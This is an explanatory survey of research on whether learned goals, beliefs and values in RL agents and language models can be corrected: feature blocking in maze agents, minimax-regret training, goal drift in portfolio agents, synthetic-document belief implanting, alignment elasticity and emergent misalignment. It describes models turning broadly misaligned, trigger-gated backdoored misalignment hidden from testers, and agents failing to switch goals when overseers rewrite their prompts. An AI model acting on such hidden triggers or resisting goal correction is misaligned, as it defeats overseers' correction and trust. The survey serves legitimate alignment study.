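Brown and Young used the maze agents introduced at the beginning to study what happens when the goal changes. They first trained 12 agents, each on a single goal object, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second goals, one copy per goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They tested the agents on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no goal had had.

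This training never requires an agent to choose between two objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating. They estimated the scores from three quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even in situations they had never trained on.

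Those preferences reflected all of an agent's training. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although it had also learnt to value crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, as the red diamond and the red cross did, the preference for that feature grew stronger and blocked the agent from learning to value the new feature.

The blocking affected even the cross, which influenced the agents' preferences more than any other shape. Shape generally had more influence than colour.

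Animals show a similar effect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment Kamin published in 1969, in which rats first learnt that a noise predicted a shock. When a light then accompanied the noise, the rats learnt nothing about the light, because the noise already predicted the shock. In 1972, Rescorla and Wagner turned this into a rule in which learning depends on the animal's prediction error. Brown and Young based their model of the maze agents partly on that work. They also note the resemblance to gradient starvation, where a strong feature leaves little gradient for a weaker one.

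### Predicting what an agent will value

The model, called latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the network with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. It simulates training on those numbers alone. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and the agent reaches a lone object with probability

eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Simulated training raises this probability for the goal object. A bonus for less certain behaviour, with weight τ, keeps the value from growing forever, so it settles at 1/τ. If the maze contains only the goal, the numbers w at the end of a stage are

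w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ.

Here, φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. The matrix S describes how easily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of others. The formula is a projection that moves w to the nearest point where the goal object is worth exactly 1/τ.

In the simplest case, S is the identity matrix, so all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other. The formula then takes the gap between the target value and the goal object's current value and splits it equally between the object's colour and shape. Suppose all values start at 0 and the target is 2.

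- **Training on a red diamond:** The object is worth 0, so the gap is 2. Red and diamond each gain 1.
- **Training on a red cross afterwards:** The cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so the gap is only 1. Red rises to 1.5, cross rises to 0.5, and diamond stays at 1.

An agent trained only on red crosses would value cross shape at 1. This agent values diamond shape twice as much as cross shape, so it would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross. It would also prefer a red diamond, which it values at 2.5, to the red cross it has just learnt to fetch, which it values at 2. More training on red crosses would not change these values, because the red cross has already reached its target value.

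If the first goal had been a blue diamond, the red cross would have started at 0 and all four features would have ended at 1. The old preferences would have persisted without blocking the new ones, and swapping the two stages would have given the same result. This fits the experiments, where order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

The real agents don't learn all features equally easily, so Brown and Young estimated S and the other settings from the agents' behaviour. With those estimates, the formula still gives a higher value for diamond than for cross after the second stage, about 0.7 against 0.3.

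### Leaving the old object in the maze

In these calculations, the second stage never lowers the value of diamonds, because it changes only the features of the new goal. Designers could change this by placing a red diamond in every second-stage maze and giving no reward for it. Brown and Young call such an object a distractor. With one present, the gradient becomes a positive number (until the goal reaches its target probability) times

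(1 − P_goal) × Sᵀφ_goal − P_distractor × Sᵀφ_distractor,

where P_goal and P_distractor are the probabilities that the agent goes to each object. The first term raises the value of the goal's features, and the second lowers the value of the distractor's.

Take the agent that has finished training on red diamonds, again with S as the identity matrix. It values the red diamond at 2 and the red cross at 1, so in the model it goes to the diamond with probability 0.67, to the cross with probability 0.24, and to neither with probability 0.09. The three features therefore change in these proportions:

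- cross: 1 − 0.24 = +0.76
- diamond: −0.67
- red: 0.76 − 0.67 = +0.09

The value of red barely changes because both objects are red, so nearly all the learning changes the values of the shapes. Training until the gradient vanishes gives values of about 1.4 for red, 1.9 for cross and −0.5 for diamond. The agent would now choose a blue cross over a red diamond.

The downward push is proportional to the probability that the agent goes to the distractor, so it is strongest while the agent still prefers diamonds and fades as it stops choosing them. The push only lowers the value of the old goal if the distractor shares features with it. If the distractor were a blue ring, the values of blue and ring would fall, but the value of diamond would stay at 1.

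The evidence for distractors is less direct than the evidence for persistence because it rests on the model; Brown and Young's main analysis of preferences leaves out the agents trained with distractors. When fitted only to agents trained without distractors, the model predicted the preferences of agents trained with them with an average error of 0.1535, compared with 0.3656 for uniform guessing. (The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the observed ones.) The model may also exaggerate how much agents learn from a distractor. It treats going to the diamond as giving up the cross, but distractors don't affect the reward in the real mazes, so a detour should reduce the total reward by only 0.1 for each extra step.

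### Does it matter which goal came first?

Brown and Young compared their full model with simpler versions. Fitted to all 298 agents, the full model had an average error of 0.1513. A version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well (0.1534), while one that considered only the last stage did much worse (0.2041). The agents' preferences clearly depended on earlier training, but which goal came first mattered much less.

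This weakens the case that early goals harden in some special way. An old goal may persist mainly because later training doesn't contradict it. However, the choice of goals may hide some effects of order. For 56 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, the two goals either shared no features or were the same object, and in those cases the simplified formula gives the same result in either order. Order also mattered more in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the models to one-stage agents and used them to predict the two-stage ones. The full model had an error of 0.1851, compared with 0.2018 for the version without order.

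The study has other limits. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that determines its initial weights and other chance events. They used one network design and one training algorithm in small mazes, and no agent went through more than two training stages. The model assumes that the values of separate features add up, so it can't represent a goal such as "fetch crosses unless they are red".

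### Searching for the levels that matter

To use a distractor, designers must guess what the agent has wrongly learnt to value. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied a way to search for distinguishing environments automatically. The method relies on regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent actually gets.

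Ordinary training maximises the average return across levels. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training puts little pressure on it to look for the cheese. But in the one maze where the cheese is elsewhere, its regret, the gap between the best possible return and its own, can be close to 1. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to choose levels with high regret, and trains the agent to minimise its worst-case regret.

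Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training for minimax regret removes the problem in theory. If training stops within some margin of the best average return, the agent can still fully pursue the wrong goal, provided that the share of levels that distinguish it from the right goal is no larger than that margin. An agent trained to within the same margin of the best minimax regret must also come within that margin of the best return in deployment. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

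In practice, the adversary works from a store of 4,096 levels. The more advanced of the two methods tested, ACCEL, repeats these steps:

1. Generate new levels, run the agent in them without training it, and estimate its regret.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in the store.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store.
4. Make small random changes to those levels, and keep the changed versions that also have high regret.

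The simpler method, prioritised level replay, omits the last step. It can repeat a useful level but can't create similar ones.

In the cheese maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. Every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked below that. In a second maze, where a dish usually lay with the cheese, ordinary training produced the right goal from about 1%. The threshold therefore depends on the task, and the 2% that helped in CoinRun isn't a safe general rule.

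ACCEL with exact regret gave the best results. It produced agents with the right goal in all three environments at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000. But calculating exact regret required a separate program that solved every level, and designers rarely have such a program for realistic tasks.

Without such a program, the method had to estimate the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. This failed in the third environment, where the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, keys were usually scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the distinguishing levels, chests were scarce, and the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret in the levels it needed, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

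A search is also limited to levels the generator can produce. ACCEL failed when none of the original levels were distinguishing and its random changes couldn't create any that were. It worked when the changes could move the cheese anywhere, even though every starting level had the cheese in the corner. To find the leftover preference for diamonds, a search would need a maze generator that could place diamonds alongside crosses, but the designers wouldn't need to know that diamonds were the problem.

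Designers would still need a reward function that is correct in whatever levels the search finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that one exists, but a reward function may well be wrong in unusual situations its designers never considered. The adversary would then find levels where the agent gets little of the specified reward, even if the agent does nothing the designers dislike in those levels.

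The regret-based agents all started from fresh networks, but one experiment is closer to correcting an existing agent. In the maze with the dish, when 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, agents from ordinary training still pursued the wrong goal after 200 million steps. They gradually stopped as the same training continued and gave them more experience of these rare levels, with no reset needed. When such levels were rarer still, ordinarily trained agents did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based agents did after 200 million.

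### Learning from failure, or from one human choice

An agent that keeps learning in deployment can itself create a situation where two goals that both fit its earlier training call for different behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, put an agent in a grid world where it earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" were therefore equally good descriptions of what it was learning.

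Once the agent became skilled at chopping trees, it usually cut them all down. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learnt to leave trees alone when few remained. So the network could still revise its goal, and it did so after pursuing the wrong one had reduced its reward. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once the last one was gone, the agent still cut them all down, and no trees were left to chop by the time it had evidence that its goal was wrong.

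Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct their CoinRun agent with much less feedback. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any information about reward. An algorithm then compared these images with the original training experience and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for reaching the coin. A person would only have to look at an example of each and choose the right one. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.42%.

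The algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it on one game, so it is hard to tell how widely it would work. To identify the coin as the goal, designers had to supply both new levels, which exposed the two possible meanings of the old reward, and a person to choose between those meanings.

### What a reset can correct

Langosco and colleagues found the same kinds of wrong goal across ten random seeds. This is close to testing a reset directly, because fully resetting a network and retraining it on the same levels amounts to trying another seed. The fresh networks learnt to go right again, since going right and getting the coin still coincided in those levels.

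Another seed could give a different result in other tasks. Shah and colleagues point out that when two goals fit the training data, which one the system learns depends on chance events, such as the initial weights, and on inductive biases, the system's built-in tendency to find some solutions more easily than others. Resetting changes the chance events but not the biases. In CoinRun, the biases seem to have been strong enough to decide the outcome.

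*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the problem. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation, behaving optimally for one is very bad for the other. If training guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in the training situations, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The proof shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often.

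We can use Brown and Young's simplified formula to compare the designers' options for the agent that first trained on red diamonds. As before, S is the identity matrix and the target value is 2. The numbers below are calculated from the model, not measured in real agents.

| Correction | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of a red diamond | Value of a blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights and train on red crosses | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
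| Reset and train on red crosses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reset and train on red diamonds and red crosses, with reward for both | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Keep the weights and train on red crosses with red diamonds as distractors | 1.4 | 1.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Reset and train on red crosses with red diamonds as distractors | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |

If the agent's weights are reset before it trains on red crosses, it no longer values diamonds, and redness no longer blocks it from learning to value crosses. But it still values red as much as cross shape, because every cross it saw was red, so it would be indifferent between a red diamond and a blue cross. If the designers wanted it to fetch crosses of any colour, resetting it again and training it in the same mazes would not fix this.

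Adding unrewarded red diamonds corrects the goal more than a reset does, even though the agent keeps its old weights. Combining the two works slightly better in the model, but the model leaves out the agent's skill at navigating mazes, which a reset would destroy. This loss looks especially wasteful under Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires that the agent already have the abilities needed for the intended goal. By this they mean that a little further training would be enough to make it perform the task well.

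If the network has lost too much plasticity to learn from the new mazes, the designers also need fresh weights or one of the gentler remedies. They could check whether the old weights are the problem by training a fresh network on the same mazes and seeing whether it learns the right goal when the old agent doesn't. If the fresh network also goes for red things, the problem is the mazes.

The third row of the table gives an estimate of how far old experience in a replay buffer could restore the old goal after a reset. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) analyses how retained experience slows later changes in an agent's behaviour. The paper's idealised agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and it learns by counting how often its environment has rewarded each.

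Suppose the environment has rewarded following the rule 100 times, and the agent started with one imaginary reward for each option. Later training rewards only the task. After 25 rewards for breaking the rule, the agent breaks it with probability 26/127, or about 20%. Breaking the rule becomes the more likely choice only after more than 100 such rewards. If the agent remembers only the last 50 rewards, 26 are enough.

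Brennan and colleagues want good conduct to last, and their experiments with small neural networks also suggest that retained experience matters. But the same persistence would protect a wrong goal. Deleting the old experience would also discard what the agent can learn from it about walls and routes. Changing the stored rewards would keep that information and make the old red-diamond mazes evidence against the old goal, provided the designers know which rewards to change.

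## Can a language model's beliefs and values be replaced after pretraining?

Developers can easily change what a language model says, but they seldom remove what it learnt in pretraining. They can put new information in the prompt, fine-tune the model on documents that treat the information as true, or train it to behave differently. Any of these might replace the old concept, so that the network no longer represents it. The old concept might instead be overlaid, staying active alongside the new one, or go unused, remaining in the weights until a different input or a little more training brings it back.

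### New meanings in the prompt

A prompt can greatly change a model's activations. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a long list of the words visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. Without being shown the grid, the model had to continue the walk with a valid neighbour.

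To see whether the model's representation came to match the grid, they averaged its activations for each word and calculated the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here, hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Later studies normalise this energy by dividing it by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of words. Suppose three words lie in a line, apple–car–bird, and the model represents each by a single number. If those numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 2 and those between all pairs to 6, so the normalised energy is 0.33. If the model instead puts "bird" at 1 and "car" at 2, the normalised energy is 0.83. Low energy means neighbours on the grid are also close together in the model.

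The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. When Park and colleagues arranged the words in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in the model's sixth layer but almost opposite each other by about the 26th, matching their positions in the ring. The model seems to have started from the words' ordinary meanings and moved away from them in its deeper layers.

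The old meanings were harder to displace when the words already had an order. Llama represents the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a new ring that no longer linked ordinary neighbours. The two strongest directions in the activations still showed the usual week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model followed the new ring anyway, so it could act on the new order while keeping the old one.

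Researchers disagree about whether the model needs the new structure. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) proposes that the model copies earlier word pairs. If "car" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the model predicts "car" the next time "apple" appears, which is always a valid neighbour on a random walk. Disabling the attention heads that do this copying makes the model perform substantially worse, so the rearranged representation could be a by-product.

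In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the two mechanisms operate together. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found the two structures in perpendicular sets of directions. They also took the average difference between activations in grid contexts and ring contexts, and added it to the activations in new ring contexts. This moved the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

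Another of their tests is less convincing. They transplanted activations from a run on the grid into a run on the ring, and the model then favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring run. But the grid run had probably contained those pairs, so the model could simply have copied predictions from the transplanted activations.

### Structures a model forms but doesn't use

Copying works for continuing a walk, but not for every task that depends on the grid. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters got only about 40% right on the four-by-four grid, although their activations reflected the grid.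 When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so those models could learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert because an observer can read it from the activations but it doesn't affect the answer.

They also tested reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which write out their intermediate steps. Some of these did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

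In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues found a way to make models use the structure (*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*). Before the test, they showed each model up to 32 demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and an answer. The demonstrations used the same kind of grid but put different fruits in the squares, so the model couldn't copy the answer from them. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families.

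The demonstrations didn't improve the model's representation of the grid, since a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could read the grid equally well with and without them. But they moved the representation into directions almost perpendicular to the ones it had occupied before. Erasing it also harmed the model's predictions more, relative to erasing random directions, than it did without demonstrations. The model had already formed the right structure and needed examples of how to use it.

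Finding the intended concept in a model's activations doesn't show that a correction has worked, because the concept may be present without guiding the model's behaviour.

### Goals that drift, and goals that stick

Developers also give an agent its goal through the prompt, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context. The agent's weights don't store this goal, and later text can weaken its influence. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced it to choose between the two. The agents also received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no orders to switch to it.

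Drift here is the fall in the share of an agent's budget that goes to stocks matching its goal. If an undisturbed agent puts 80% of its budget into such stocks and an agent under pressure puts in 60%, the drift is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, the four agents ended with drift between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

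In another test, the agents first pursued profit as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. A stronger prompt wasn't enough to prevent drift from that goal, and most agents drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. The main cause seems to have been the record of their own earlier actions. In most cases, drift was much lower when the researchers replaced that record with one token repeated to the same length. When they cleared the context but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer increased with the length of the first phase. Arike and colleagues conclude that the agents were continuing a pattern, though they call one of their main tests of this only suggestive.

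*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer agents, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these agents kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps with only minor fluctuations. But when they took over from an older agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

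Menon and colleagues also tested whether designers could change an agent's goal on purpose. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini agents switched, as did a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts.

A record of past behaviour can therefore change an agent's prompted goal by accident, and it can also make that goal too hard to change deliberately. The maze agents in the previous section kept old goals in their weights, whereas here the old goal persists in the transcript. Designers can remove it by starting a new transcript, but the agent then loses whatever else it had learnt from its context.

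### How deeply can fine-tuning implant a fact?

To make a change last without a prompt, developers have to alter the weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared ways of making a model believe something false, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences.
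2. Have a language model write 40,000 varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
3. Add 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the model doesn't bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict all this text, as in pretraining.

They compared this with the most persuasive of 20 system prompts and with AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly to change single associations, such as the temperature in "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F". To implant a whole story with AlphaEdit, they split it into single-sentence claims and edited each one. They tested 24 false facts, from plausible recent news to a law of gravity that contradicts basic physics, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B.

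A model that really believed the claim about cakes should use it even when nobody mentions it. Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment budget. The prompted and document-trained models generally used the false temperature in such tasks. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. This may be because a model has learned many recipes and oven instructions that imply the old temperature, and editing one association needn't affect the others.

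Slocum and colleagues told the models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false and asked them to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the implanted fact for four turns. Prompted models abandoned the fact much more often than document-trained models, which mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. Reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference to a document-trained Qwen3-32B.

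The least plausible facts were fragile even after document training. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. The original law was still in the weights, and the type of question determined which law the model used.

### Has the old fact gone?

Slocum and colleagues looked for the old facts inside the models by training linear probes to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. But the probes did the same for prompted models, which often gave up the new claims under pressure. This probe result therefore can't show that a new fact has replaced an old one.

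A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they hadn't trained the model on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to separate true from false, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the others. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

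A model may believe a false claim even if probes can distinguish it from true ones. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on that. The falsehoods that the probes didn't detect also need careful interpretation, because they were the ones the model had learnt least about in pretraining. For the most recent events, it had no contradicting data at all. Document training therefore had little to replace in the cases where it came closest to complete success.

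A new belief also doesn't have to involve new concepts. A model that comes to believe cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F still uses the same concepts of cakes, ovens and temperature. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they tested isolated facts, not large systems of belief or values.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger give an unusually clear example of a model not using an old fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of different false facts. Each document was preceded by a tag containing its fact, and the model learned to predict only the document. They then put false facts it had not seen in training in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100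 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When challenged, the model still held these beliefs less firmly than models trained on documents about one particular fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network makes more likely, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. In the original model, these words came up much more when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained a true one, but the trained model showed no increase.

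Yet the model retained the old facts. Its training data included ordinary questions with an empty tag or no tag, paired with the original model's answers, so that it would behave as before when nobody supplied a fact. The same weights can therefore support either belief, and a model that shows no internal sign of conflict while the tag is in use can still revert as soon as its context changes.

Training a model directly on one false fact can also damage its general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. When Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various things were real or fictional, the models trained on a single false fact had lost much of this ability, while the model with the tag had kept most of it.

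### Does pretraining pull a model back?

Alignment training is meant to change a model's values or conduct, for example by teaching it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learnt in pretraining.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record it, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of a tenth takes about 3.3. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most bits overall by favouring the largest dataset.

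Suppose the model compresses a huge pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller new one, D₃. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enlarging D₃ worsens the fit to both of the others, but worsens the fit to D₂ faster, by a factor of the order of

|D₁| / |D₂|.

If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the model loses its alignment roughly 10,000 times as fast as it loses its pretraining. This is like two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

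The proof makes three strong assumptions: the datasets don't overlap, their contents follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and the model perfectly learns the opening of every response, up to a length that increases with the model's size. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main theoretical limitation. A more serious problem may be that the proof treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, in no particular order. Real models are trained on them one after another, and catastrophic forgetting shows that recent data can have far more influence than its share of the total would suggest.

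Their experiments come closer to real training. To test for resistance, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then took pairs of copies, one earlier and one later, and trained each on the other's answers. The later copy had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the earlier copies' answers might simply have been easier to predict, which would also lower the loss. The later copies had also already passed through the earlier state, which could make it easier to return to.

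To test for rebound, researchers trained models to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews were more positive at first but more negative after the second round of training. The change was fast at first and then levelled off. A similar experiment on safe and unsafe answers gave the same pattern, which was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

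The spring comparison suggests that a larger alignment dataset should hold its position better, as a stiffer spring would, but the models with more positive training turned negative faster. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a stronger pull on these models, which had moved further from their pretrained state. The effect of longer pretraining could also arise because overtrained models are more sensitive, which would make them move quickly in any direction, including away from their pretrained behaviour. Because the second stage trained the models to write negative reviews, their turn towards negativity can't show whether pretraining pulled them back or they were responding to new data as any model would.

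Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, because they fine-tuned aligned models on harmless instructions that didn't oppose the earlier training. They compared examples that produced large gradients with ones that produced moderate gradients. After training on the large-gradient examples, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's output probabilities were at a distance of 0.14 from those of its pretrained version and 0.25 from those of its aligned version. After training on the moderate-gradient examples, these distances were 0.18 and 0.17. The large-gradient examples, though harmless, thus left the model closer to its pretrained behaviour than the moderate-gradient ones did, as elasticity predicts.

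The large-gradient examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which conflict with a chat model's tendency to write at length, so part of the movement might be a change of style. Bach and colleagues found that the gradients from these examples also pointed more towards the pretrained weights in parts of the last layer, but the association was modest and was absent in the middle layers. Training on the moderate examples preserved more of the model's safety behaviour than training on random ones.

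### A little training, a broad change

A small dataset can change a model's whole character after pretraining, so pretraining doesn't dominate everything that comes after it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers call this spread of bad behavior to unrelated questions emergent misalignment, and they found it in several other models too.

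What the model learned depended on why it was writing the code. In an earlier version of the work, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues changed the training data so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment didn't appear, so the insecure code can't have caused it by itself. It's plausible that the model had already learned a concept of a malicious or careless author in pretraining. Training on unexplained bad code would then strengthen that concept, which affects many kinds of answer, instead of building a new one. This is still a conjecture, since Nature Asia reports that it is unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others.

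The change can also stay hidden. Models trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger became misaligned only when that trigger was present. Someone who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would not see the misalignment.

Ordinary attempts to prevent or correct broad misalignment can also hide it by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three of them. One mixes the bad training data with harmless data, and another fine-tunes the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without the instruction. All three could make a model look well behaved on standard tests. But when the context resembled the original bad training data, the models showed the same broad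 misalignment as models trained without these measures.

As with the red-diamond agent trained on mazes with only crosses, the corrections left the old behaviour intact in situations they didn't cover.

### Why behaviour can change when concepts don't

Elasticity suggests that a small dataset has little lasting effect, while emergent misalignment shows that one can have a large effect. Both can be true if fine-tuning mostly changes how readily a model uses what it already knows. Pretraining text was written by careful and careless programmers, and by kind and cruel people, so a model has to represent all of them to predict the text well. Fine-tuning can then change the model's conduct quickly because it doesn't need to create a new character. For the same reason, a little more training or a different context can bring the old conduct back.

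This reading explains the results with tags and triggers well, but the evidence for it is mostly behavioural. Easy reversal alone can't confirm it, because a model that has lost a behaviour might also relearn it quickly from scratch. A better test would include a model that never had the behaviour, as Lee and colleagues did when they suppressed a model's Korean. Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments included no such model, since all their models came from ordinary pretraining.

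Such a test could also give different results for different parts of a model's values. For example, a model could lose its inclination to write insecure code while keeping its knowledge of what makes code insecure. Designers would usually want that outcome, because a model without the knowledge couldn't find security flaws. They need to remove the connection between the knowledge and the model's conduct, which the tests used for implanted facts don't measure directly.

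Another approach is to shape a model's values during pretraining. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, which they expect would be expensive but would make the final model easier to shape. Their theory implies that values learnt from a large share of the pretraining text would be much harder to remove than values added afterwards. That would protect good values against later fine-tuning, but also make a mistake in the pretraining data harder to correct.

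## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is stated in change?

New concepts can leave a good goal without a clear meaning, although keeping the old ones can also keep a wrong goal in place. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and the goal then can't rank any of the states the model describes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

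Formally, the goal is a utility function that assigns a number to every state in the agent's old model, O₀. The new model, O₁, has different states, and the function is undefined for them. An agent that valued only certain sensory inputs would avoid this problem, because its inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory. Designers care about the outside world, and an agent that values a signal may tamper with it.

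### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc's solution translates each new state into old ones. A function φ gives the probability that a new state corresponds to each old state, and the new state's value is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. The choice of φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have almost the same structure, φ should match their states almost one to one.

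To find φ, de Blanc adds a function in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse, and searches for the pair that minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the two models swapped.

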